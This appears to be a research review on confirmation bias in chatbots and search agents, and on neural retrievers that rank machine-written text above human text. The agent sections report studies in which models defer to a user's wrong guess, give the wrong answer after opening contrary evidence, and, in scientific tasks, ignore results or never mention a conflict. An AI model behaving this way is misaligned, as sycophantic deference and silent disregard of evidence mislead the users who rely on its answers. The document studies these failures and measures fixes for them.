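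A chatbot can give the other side without criticising the user. Leung and Urminsky tested this by having 793 people ask one of two chatbots their own questions about how age affects mental abilities. Both chatbots kept their answers to about 250 words, but one gave the most relevant answer and the other gave a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the balanced answer ended up 0.58 points more positive about ageing on the rating scale, and found the answer just as useful and relevant. A search engine that returned balanced results had about the same effect (0.60 points). These experiments show that broader answers change beliefs, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate.

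Asking users to correct for their own slant worked less well. A second search did not weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs. In another study, people imagined before searching how the opposite search term might have changed their view. This nearly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points, but somebody has to remind users before every search. The researchers did not compare reminders and broader answers in the same experiment.

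Developers can build the correction into the system instead. An AI-assisted version of Bing sometimes changed the query "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't do this consistently, and people's beliefs about caffeine still depended on the query they used. On a subject with a lot of misinformation, rewriting every query to broaden the search can show people false claims they would otherwise not have seen. Developers could also let users choose a broader search. In a survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

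## Confirmation bias in models: how AI agents test and search for evidence

An AI agent that writes its own search queries can write one-sided ones, like a person who searches only for the risks of coffee, and the user may never see them. Researchers have tested models for this tendency with a number puzzle, in which the model chooses what to test, and with small collections of invented documents that the model has to search.

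### The 2-4-6 task

Batista and Griffiths studied people misled by agreeable chatbots by adapting a puzzle so that the chatbot, rather than the player, chose the examples. In the original experiment, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2-4-6, which fit a hidden rule. The students wrote down new sets of numbers, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

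Only six students got the rule right at the first attempt. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers rise by two. A student with that guess might test 8-10-12 and 20-22-24 and hear "yes" both times. Both sets also fit the true rule, so these tests can't reveal the mistake. Testing 2-4-7, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a "yes" and show that the guess is wrong.

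Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted a student's stated reasoning by the number that fitted it. The ratio averaged 1.79 for students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong, or about one contradicting set for every four that fitted. The successful students also tested more sets before announcing a rule (8.0 on average, compared with 3.7), so patience may account for some of the difference.

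### When testing likely cases makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that this behaviour is not always a bias. They call it a positive test strategy, in which people examine cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", the guess "rising by two" is too broad. The set 1-3-5 refutes the guess because it fits the guess but gets a "no". Sets that break the guess can't refute it, because they always get the "no" that the player expects. If the true rule is "three even numbers", sets of either kind can refute the guess. Wason deliberately chose a rule broad enough to include the obvious guesses, so sets that fitted them always got a "yes".

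Positive tests, which check cases a theory includes, are often the better choice when the thing in question is rare. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's theory about who gets it also covers 100 people, 60 of whom are ill. The theory wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 sick ones. Examining someone it includes will expose an error 40% of the time, while examining someone it leaves out will expose one about 4% of the time (40 out of 900). If the theory and the true rule each cover a share *p* of all cases, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to refute the theory as a test of a case it leaves out, which is nine times here.

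A low ratio of tests that contradict the guess to tests that fit it is therefore a sign of poor testing only if the true rule is likely to be broader than the guess.

### Language models as players

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had each language model play 80 games. Every game began with a set of numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model guessed the rule, tested a new set and was told whether that set followed the hidden rule. A game counted as solved if any guess was right, even if the model didn't identify it as the answer. The study tested eight models, which the paper counts as eleven because three played both with and without a reasoning step before each answer.

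The models' success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With extra instructions, Gemini reached 78%, the highest rate in the paper. Every model ran more tests that fitted its guess than tests that contradicted it, and the ratio of contradicting to fitting tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. GPT-4o solved nine of 80 games, all with its first guess. In the other 71, its first guess was wrong and it never found the right answer.

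Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to some of the games. Jhaveri and colleagues describe their hidden rules as generally broad, but one rule, "all numbers end with 1", fits only one set in 1,000. In that game, a model that wrongly guessed "descending order" could refute its guess by testing a descending set such as 9-6-3.

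The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first told the model to pick a feature of the example and test a set with the opposite feature. The second told it to look for two rules, one for the sets that followed the hidden rule (called DAX) and one for all the others (called MED). Among the six models that reasoned before answering, average success rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and to 57% with the second. The paper's main figure, 56%, is the average of the two. When models answered without reasoning first, the first instruction raised success by 6 percentage points and the second lowered it by 6.

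Both instructions usually led to more contradicting tests, but they may have helped in other ways too. Thinking in opposites raised the success rate of one model, QwQ-32B, from 50% to 59% with almost no change in its ratio. In an easier version of the game, where models saw a list of the possible rules, the same instruction roughly doubled the ratio for two models but barely changed their success rates. Klayman and Ha describe a similar result from a 1980 experiment with people. Players who looked for DAX and MED rules tested each rule with examples they expected to fit it, so they ran even fewer contradicting tests than usual, but they did much better.

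### Training the habit into a model

An instruction works only if someone remembers to include it, so Jhaveri and colleagues recorded the tests that two Qwen3 models chose when told to think in opposites, then gave the same models further training (fine-tuning) to choose such tests without being told. The larger model's success rate rose from 41% to 64%. The smaller model's rose from 21% to 35%, an increase just short of statistical significance.

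The researchers also tested the trained models on two other tasks. In the first, a model places objects on a machine and must work out which ones switch it on, and by what rule. The larger model improved from 57% to 77%, while the smaller one hardly changed (32% to 34%). In the second, a model gets up to five more tries at competition mathematics problems it has answered wrongly. The smaller model improved from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while the larger model's gains were not significant.

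Neither model clearly improved on both tasks, so the training transferred only in part. The mathematics result is also hard to interpret because the study did not include a model trained on ordinary games. The gain could come from general practice at revising answers.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so these success rates are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

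### Searching with a user's wrong guess

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten mostly newer models on a task closer to everyday use. They generated collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents from the time support the true author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later ones credit Maren Corvane.

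In one condition, the user asks only the question. In another, the user adds: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The documents and the search tool stay the same. The agent can take up to eight actions. Each action either runs a search, which returns up to three titles with short excerpts, or opens a document.

The table shows how the wrong suggestion changed the results across 200 such collections. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the true author. The first three columns of figures are changes in percentage points. The last is the share of cases in which an agent with the wrong suggestion opened counter-evidence and still gave the wrong name.

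| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence retrieved | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong name after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
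| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

Opus 5's small changes were not statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss either. Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were empty.

### Where the counter-evidence gets lost

The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna's searches found it in 76% of the collections when the user made no suggestion, but in only 20.5% when the user suggested the wrong name. With the suggestion, the share of Luna's queries that contained that name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool counts the words that a query and a document share, so a search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that credit Corvane.

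Searching for the name is a positive test, and a natural way to check a claim. It failed here because documents supporting the wrong name were available, while those supporting the right name didn't need to mention Corvane. Xiao and Yu can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from the effect of repeating the user's words in the search. A search engine that matches meaning might return documents supporting both names for the same query, and the loss could be smaller.

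When the user made a suggestion, Qwen3-Next's search results still included counter-evidence documents in 66% of the collections, but it opened one of them in only 25.5%, compared with 58% when the user made no suggestion.

Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened the counter-evidence almost as often as they did without the suggestion, but they didn't always follow it. After opening it, GLM-5 gave the wrong name in 25% of cases, up from 1% without the suggestion. For MiniMax the figure rose from 23% to 45%, so it was often wrong even when it hadn't been misled. The documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, so the agents probably didn't overlook the relevant fact. On a long web page, they could also miss it.

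Agents doing scientific work also ignore evidence they have found. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that in 68% of the records examined, the agent gathered a result but didn't use it. In only 26% of the records did the agent revise a belief after evidence refuted it. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological datasets. Claude agents noticed the loss, but their answers still earned 77% of the credit, possibly because the agents relied on what they already knew about biology. But when the researchers reversed the evidence instead, in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

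### Confirmation bias or trust in the user?

The drop in accuracy might not come from confirmation bias. The documents disagree, and a user who names a particular person may know something, so an agent could reasonably treat the suggestion as extra evidence. When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points, depending on the model.

Luna's accuracy rose the most with correct user suggestions (30.5 points) and fell the most with wrong ones (43.5 points). The suggestions would therefore improve its accuracy overall if more than about 59% of them were correct (43.5/(43.5 + 30.5)).

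Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, but the only significant change was GLM-5's improvement. The result might mean that agents defer to users and aren't attached to their own guesses, or only that they hold guesses about fictional people loosely because they have little basis for them. Xiao and Yu conclude that the effect of users' suggestions is compatible with confirmation bias, trust or sycophancy. A clearer test would attribute the same name to a source that the agent has good reason to distrust.

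Training an agent to discount users' suggestions could prevent the losses from wrong ones, but it would also remove the gains from correct ones. Training it to search for alternatives would avoid that problem.

### Telling agents to read both sides

Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six of the models, again with a user who suggested the wrong name. They told the agent either to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen ("Read both sides") or to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis ("Seek contrary evidence"). The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, compared with no instruction.

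| Model | Main problem | Read both sides | Seek contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not retrieved | +16.5 | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not retrieved | +21.0 | +40.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | Not opened | +1.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | Not heeded | +11.2 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Not heeded | −12.5 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | −2.0 | −1.0 |

An agent can fully follow the instruction to "read both sides" without searching again, because the instruction covers only the candidates it has already seen. Even so, the instruction led Luna and Sol to retrieve counter-evidence about 20 points more often, and their accuracy rose by a similar amount. Qwen3-Next opened counter-evidence only 4 points more often. Telling Qwen3-Next to seek contrary evidence raised the rate at which it opened counter-evidence by 22.5 points and its accuracy by 23.

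GLM-5 already opened documents nearly every time they appeared, so opening more of them can't explain its improvement. The instructions probably changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate, possibly because an agent following the instruction also looks for evidence against a right answer it has already found. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and six models are too few to show which instruction suits which problem.

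### Dead ends and first results

An agent's earlier unproductive searches can also make it less likely to change its approach. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten unproductive search steps and told them to continue. Compared with agents given an equally long but neutral record, seven models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch to a productive search. Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely, and MiniMax was unaffected. In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, so the agents did not seem to be defending their own work.

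The order of search results had a larger effect on most models. Rankers favor some documents over others, so Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to always contain one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The agents had three actions, enough to search once and open two documents. Moving the wrong document from second place to first increased the rate of wrong answers by 66 percentage points for MiniMax, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 for Opus 5 and 7.6 for GLM-5. GLM-5's figure is low partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of these trials.

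Opus 5's mistakes came from not reading enough. When the wrong document came first, it opened a document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other 142. Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in almost every trial but still gave the wrong answer 69% of the time.

When the researchers put all the relevant documents into the prompt, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. This was an easier task, because the agents saw three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and didn't have to choose what to open. But order can matter even when models don't search. *MisleadQA* (2026) reports that one type of misleading passage led models to the wrong answer 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct passage, and 3.9% when it came after.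 In that test, the first passage was also closer to the question, which may have contributed.

Agents that do longer research may depend less on the order of results. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) placed misleading material at the front of the search results, at the back, or throughout. The systems adopted the false conclusion at almost the same rate each time (66.2%, 64.5% and 65.5%). How much research remained after the agent saw the material mattered far more than the material's rank. An agent limited to three actions has little chance to find a correction, but these systems searched for much longer and still adopted the false conclusion about two-thirds of the time.

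## Search rankings that favour machine-written text

People and AI agents that read only the first few search results depend heavily on the software that ranks them. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found rankers that put machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. This source bias most likely comes from the examples developers use to train the rankers. Rankers seem to learn other preferences from the same examples, such as favouring encyclopedic summaries over practical instructions.

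### Keyword and neural ranking

Keyword ranking scores a document by the words it shares with the query. In a classic formula called TF-IDF, each shared word has the weight

number of times the word appears in the document × log(N/n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. In a collection of a million documents, with base-10 logarithms, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has a weight of 3 per appearance, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.3. A later formula, BM25, limits the reward for repetition. With typical settings, a word that appears ten times counts only about twice as much as a word that appears once.

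Neural retrievers represent the query and each passage as lists of numbers called vectors. They score a passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two vectors and adding the results. For example, if vectors had two numbers instead of hundreds, a query (2, 1) would give a passage (3, 1) a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and a passage (1, 2) a score of 4, so the first passage would rank higher.

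To train a search retriever, developers usually start with a language model and a set of queries for which people have marked a relevant passage. One of the most widely used sets, MS MARCO, contains questions from web searches. For each query, developers also supply negatives, which are passages that the training treats as irrelevant. Some negatives are passages that people marked as relevant to other queries. Others, called hard negatives, are passages that a search system ranked highly for the query but nobody marked as relevant to it.

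The training procedure turns the scores into a probability for the relevant passage,

P = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the passages,

and adjusts the retriever to reduce the penalty −ln P. If the relevant passage scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and 0, P is about 67% and the penalty is 0.41. Raising the relevant passage's score to 3 increases P to 84% and cuts the penalty to 0.17.

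This method, called contrastive training, pulls the query's vector towards the relevant passage and pushes it away from the negatives. Any trait that separates relevant passages from negatives lowers the penalty, even one unrelated to the question.

### The first evidence

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) named source bias. The researchers had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages, and had ChatGPT rewrite the abstracts as well. They and some of their colleagues then compared 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from each collection, without knowing which was which. They judged both versions equally relevant to the query in all the abstract pairs and 98% of the Wikipedia pairs.

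Retrievers did about as well searching only the rewrites as searching only the human-written versions. When it searched both versions together, the retriever ANCE put a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant Llama rewrite first for 24.7%. All four neural retrievers in the study favoured the rewrites in both collections, although the gap was smaller over the top five results than for the first result.

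BM25 favoured the human-written abstracts, by 26.7% to 21.0%. But many search systems pass their top results to a re-ranker, a slower model that sorts them again. Dai and colleagues used a neural re-ranker, monoT5, to sort BM25's top 100 results. It put a relevant human-written abstract first for 19.7% of queries and a rewrite first for 39.7%. A search system can therefore have a source bias even if its first stage uses only keywords.

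### A measure that ignores relevance

These percentages count only results that someone has labelled relevant, which can hide what a ranking favours. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which human-written pages take six of the top ten places, including the first two. A standard relevance measure still gives the machine-written pages the higher total, 0.93 to 0.68, because nobody has judged the top two pages for relevance.

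One proposed measure, NDSR@k (normalized discounted source ratio), is the weighted share of the top k results that come from one source. Each result has a weight of 1/log2(1 + rank), so the top five have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, for a total of 2.95.

Suppose machine-written pages rank 1, 2 and 4, and human-written pages rank 3 and 5. Weighted by rank, the machine share is (1 + 0.63 + 0.43)/2.95, or 0.70, and the human share is 0.30. The human share minus the machine share is −0.40. Without the weights, the difference would be −0.20 (two-fifths minus three-fifths). The scale runs from −1, when all the top results are machine-written, to +1, when all are human-written.

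### Similar architecture or low perplexity?

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers favour machine text because they are similar in architecture and pre-training to the models that write it. They also found that the rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals when measured with BERT, a language model that many retrievers are based on.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the second idea into a fuller explanation in *Perplexity Trap*. They argue that retrievers use low perplexity as a sign of relevance because language modelling and retrieval training partly reward the same thing. In their account, a change to a passage's internal representation that makes the text easier to predict also tends to raise its relevance score. Their correction, CDC, estimates how much perplexity contributes to each score and removes that part.

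If either explanation were complete, most retrievers built on language models would favour machine-written text. The early studies could not test this well because nearly all the neural retrievers they examined had been trained on MS MARCO or similar labelled data, so any of their results could have come from the labels instead.

### Thirteen retrievers on fourteen datasets

In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrievers trained in different ways. Five were trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant. Another five were general-purpose embedding models, which learn from a mixture of tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other three learned from unlabelled text, for example by matching neighbouring parts of the same document.

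The researchers tested each retriever on 14 datasets of human-written passages and Llama 2 rewrites. The last column of the table gives the range of the retrievers' average differences in NDSR@5, where a negative number means machine text ranked higher.

| Type of retriever | Number | Tests in which machine text ranked higher | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on relevance labels | 5 | 70 of 70 | −0.11 to −0.10 |
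| General-purpose | 5 | 29 of 70 | −0.07 to +0.20 |
| Trained without labels | 3 | 16 of 42 | −0.02 to +0.17 |

An average of −0.10 means machine text took 55% of the weighted places in the top five and human text 45%. The advantage is modest, but it was larger on some subjects. One retriever's difference was −0.34 on a collection of Covid-19 research.

The researchers then fine-tuned the three retrievers that had been trained without labels on MS MARCO, a labelled dataset. On that dataset, Contriever's score fell from +0.280, a clear preference for human text, to +0.012, almost no preference. Its average across all 14 datasets fell from +0.02 to −0.07, and SimCSE's fell from +0.17 to −0.09. Because each retriever kept the same architecture, this is strong evidence that the labelled training changed its preference.

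Fine-tuning sometimes reduced the preference for machine text. On the HotpotQA dataset, Contriever strongly favoured the rewrites before fine-tuning (−0.273) and was almost neutral afterwards (−0.004). Training on MS MARCO seems to bring very different retrievers closer to the same mild preference for machine text. It also makes them better at search. Contriever's NDCG@5, a measure of ranking quality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.504 to 0.676 on MS MARCO, so developers have a good reason to keep using labels.

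The rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, which could also have helped them rank higher. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with machine-written versions longer than the originals, the bias shrank. But the five label-trained retrievers still favoured machine text in 64 of 70 tests. A different model wrote the longer versions, so length was not the only change.

### How labels could teach the preference

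In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. Huang and colleagues point out that relevant passages often come from edited sources written to answer questions, while negatives come from a broader and messier set of sources. A retriever that learns to rank polished text higher will therefore also rank machine text higher.

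They also prove that contrastive training encourages this shortcut. For a given query, the ideal score of a passage is

ln(its probability among relevant passages / its probability among negatives),

plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. This score has one part that depends on the passage's content and another that depends on its surface traits.

For example, suppose that among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant ones are polished but only 40% of the negatives are. Polish then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to the score, and a lack of polish subtracts 0.41. Given two passages that differ only in polish, the retriever assigns the polished one a probability of 69%. If relevant passages and negatives were polished equally often, the surface part of the score would be ln 1, or zero, and neither passage would have an advantage.

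The traits the researchers measured explain very little by themselves. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and the retriever's score was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in the score.

The vectors provide better evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference between the vectors of relevant passages and those of passages treated as irrelevant, then did the same for machine rewrites and human originals. In most datasets, the two differences pointed in a similar direction, far more so than random vectors would. Machine rewriting therefore tends to move a passage's vector in the direction the retriever has learned to associate with relevance.

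### Following retrievers through training

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, also tested the same retrievers before and after training, using the two collections from the original study by Dai and colleagues. The table shows how Contriever's rankings of the Wikipedia passages changed with training. Each percentage is the share of queries for which the human-written or machine-written version of the relevant passage ranked first.

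| Contriever's training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Then human-written Wikipedia passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Then machine rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

After training on MS MARCO, four retrievers tested on two collections favoured machine text in seven of eight cases. In three of the eight, however, the retriever had favoured machine text more strongly before this training. Three of the retrievers also became much worse at finding relevant passages in at least one collection. Contriever did not, so its results are the most informative.

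Training on the human-written Wikipedia passages made all four retrievers favour human text in that collection, while training on human-written scientific abstracts had mixed effects. Training on machine rewrites made retrievers favour machine text in seven of eight cases. Developers therefore have reason to check who wrote their training passages as well as who labelled them.

The Wikipedia result seems to conflict with another test by Huang and colleagues. In that test, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of the Wikipedia collection, favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, by an average of −0.263. The two experiments used different starting models and may have used different kinds of negatives. Xion and Nejdl also tested their retrievers on the collection that had supplied the training passages, so familiarity may have given the human-written versions an advantage.

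Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation more directly. They added a word-prediction component to each retriever to measure perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations. For each query, they checked whether the version with lower perplexity also received the higher relevance score. If perplexity were the cause, this should happen much more than half the time, but the rates were near or below 50%. For Contriever on the scientific abstracts, the rate was 42.2% before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards.

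This probe also has a weakness, because its word-predicting component came from the original BERT model and may give poor estimates once training has changed the rest of the retriever. But its results agree with the very weak correlations that Huang and colleagues found by measuring perplexity with a separate language model. Perplexity may be one of several traits that machine text shares with relevant passages, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

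Both studies also found that retrievers trained without labels have no consistent preference, and that those trained on MS MARCO usually favour machine text. Similar architecture alone therefore can't explain the preference. The studies reached opposite results with Wikipedia passages, so it is less clear which other labelled datasets have this effect.

### Changing the negatives

If the bias comes from a difference between relevant passages and negatives, making the two groups more alike should reduce it. Huang and colleagues trained one retriever on MS MARCO with the usual mixture of negatives, and another using only passages marked as relevant to other queries as negatives. The average difference in NDSR@5 was −0.097 for the first retriever and −0.023 for the second.

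Part of that improvement comes from preferences in opposite directions cancelling out. When the researchers averaged the size of the preference on each dataset, ignoring its direction, the average fell by roughly half in three repeated runs, from 0.085–0.099 to 0.041–0.053.

The change also made the rankings slightly worse, with average NDCG@5 falling from 0.493 to 0.475, because hard negatives train a retriever to distinguish between similar passages. In another version, the researchers kept hard negatives but chose them only from passages that people had marked as relevant to some other query. The bias was again −0.023, and average NDCG@5 was 0.478. Hard negatives therefore don't cause much source bias unless they come from a pool of less polished text.

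### Removing one direction from the vectors

Developers can also correct a retriever after training. Huang and colleagues subtracted the vectors of human-written passages from those of their machine rewrites and averaged the differences to find a typical direction. They then removed the part of every passage's vector that lay along it:

new vector = old vector − (old vector · direction) × direction,

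where the direction has length 1 and the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add calculation that produces a relevance score. It is like describing places on a map by how far east they are and leaving out how far north.

For the five label-trained retrievers, this correction left 13% to 68% of the average bias across 14 datasets. The researchers estimated the direction from datasets other than the one they were testing, so the correction did not need rewrites of the same passages. It also worked on text by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, leaving 24% to 52% of the bias on five datasets. On the original rewrites of those five datasets, it left an average of 51% of the bias, compared with 65% for the perplexity correction by Wang and colleagues.

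The method seems to reduce ranking quality very little. In an earlier version of the experiment, which estimated a separate direction for each dataset, average NDCG@5 fell by 0.001 to 0.003. The method needs no retraining, but a single direction can't capture every way a machine rewrites text. For one Wikipedia passage, the rewrite moved the vector against the typical direction, so removing that direction could not properly correct the change.

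A correction can also go too far. Dai and colleagues added a training penalty whenever a machine rewrite scored higher than its human original. A weak penalty barely changed ANCE's preference for machine text, and a strong one replaced it with a larger preference for human text. Developers therefore have to decide how much machine text they want in the results before they can tell whether a correction has worked.

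### Why keyword rankings favour human text

Keyword formulas don't learn from relevance labels, yet they tend to favour human-written text when people write the queries. Huang and colleagues attribute this to word choice. Machine rewrites often replace common words with more formal ones, such as "significant" for "important" and "typically" for "mostly", so a search that uses the common word matches the human version better.

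The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of the professors, where the penalty was lowest when the model's prediction matched the corpus. Suppose people use "important" in 80% of queries and "significant" in the other 20%. Human-written documents use the two words in the same proportions, but machine-written ones use "important" 40% of the time and "significant" 60%. A keyword method that scores documents by how likely they are to produce the query's words gives the human-written documents an average penalty of 0.50 and the machine-written ones 0.84. If a machine also writes the queries, using "important" in 40% of them, the penalties are 1.05 and 0.67, so the machine-written documents have the advantage.

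To test this, Huang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the documents in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the queries. They measured the preference over the top 200 results, again on a scale from −1 for machine text to +1 for human text. With human queries, BM25 favoured human text in every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.37. With machine-written queries, the preference was smaller in every dataset and sometimes reversed. In a collection of forum questions and answers, it fell from 0.37 to 0.01.

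The preference correlated closely with how well the words in the documents matched those in the queries, at 0.93 to 0.96 for four keyword methods. The pattern did not depend entirely on rewriting, because BM25 also favoured human answers, by 0.15, when it used people's questions to search a mixture of human and original ChatGPT text.

AI agents that write their own queries could therefore weaken the advantage that keyword search gives to human authors. But rankings do not depend only on whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In MS MARCO, BM25 still favoured human documents by 0.19 when GPT-4 had rewritten the queries.

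### Documents that are hard to find

A retriever can also learn from labels to favour some kinds of human writing over others. People who label search data check only a small part of a collection, and the documents they mark as relevant are not a random sample. For the MIRACL dataset, labellers wrote questions based on the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so opening paragraphs were more likely to count as relevant than later ones.

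Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call the resulting preference a relevance prior, the probability that a document is relevant before anyone has asked a question. They trained a simple classifier on a retriever's document vectors, without any queries, to predict which documents people had marked as relevant. The classifier also worked on new documents from many datasets, though hardly better than chance on some scientific and medical ones. When they repeated this with three recent retrievers, the priors correlated moderately with one another (0.49 to 0.69).

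They then compared the prior with each document's findability, which is the average of 1/rank over the queries for which the document is relevant. A document ranked beyond 100 for a query scores 0 for that query. A document that ranks first for one query and fourth for another has a findability of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. In most datasets, relevant documents with a low prior were harder to find with neural retrievers. BM25 showed no consistent pattern.

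Valentini and colleagues used an artificial example to show how labels can cause such a gap. They put the meaningless mark "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others, then fine-tuned two small retrievers. In a test where half of the relevant documents had the mark, the retrievers found unmarked relevant documents less easily than marked ones. BM25 showed no such difference, and neither did retrievers trained on data in which the mark was equally common in both groups.

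The cause is harder to establish with real documents, because other features, such as length, may also make them easier to find. The researchers therefore matched high-prior and low-prior Wikipedia paragraphs on several such features and had a language model write questions for them. Neural retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs much more easily, while the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. This makes the learned prior a plausible cause, but the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

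A language model described how high-prior and low-prior documents differed, to show what the prior favoured. Another model then tried to sort new documents using each description, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Collection | Favoured documents | Disfavoured documents | Correctly sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Full explanations | Short fragments with isolated facts | 78% |
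| Stack Exchange answers | Theory and concepts | Step-by-step practical instructions | 74% |
| Web pages | Clean educational text | Badly formatted or commercial text | 69% |
| Scientific abstracts | Health and behaviour | Mathematical and technical subjects | 59% |

Some of these preferences are useful. Retrievers are usually right to rank a badly formatted sales page low, because it is unlikely to answer most questions. But a preference for theory over step-by-step instructions probably doesn't help someone with a broken dishwasher. Some filters for training data also favour educational writing, so practical and informal text may be at a disadvantage both when developers build a corpus and when a chatbot searches the web.

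### Short passages, early answers and exact names

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a passage's form can matter more than whether it contains the answer. Each test used 250 queries, with pairs of passages that differed in one feature. The retrievers scored passages higher when they were short, put the key sentence first, repeated the name in the query or spelled it exactly as the query did.

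For example, when the query was which series "Lost Verizon" belongs to, a single sentence identifying it as an episode of *The Simpsons* scored higher than the same sentence followed by plot details. That preference may be reasonable, since the extra details don't help answer the question. It becomes a problem when a useful article that gives the answer halfway through ranks below a page that mentions the subject only in its first line.

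The preference for exact spelling could affect some groups more than others. When a query asked when "Seyhun" was born, a passage about the Iranian architect scored higher if it used that spelling than if it called him Houshang Seyhoun. Names from languages that don't use the Latin alphabet often have several English spellings, so information about people with such names may be harder to find.

Some of these preferences do not come from relevance labels. Contriever trained without labels was worse than the label-trained retrievers at recognising answers, and tended to score a passage containing the answer below one that only named the subject. Training on labels can therefore correct this fault while adding a preference for machine text.

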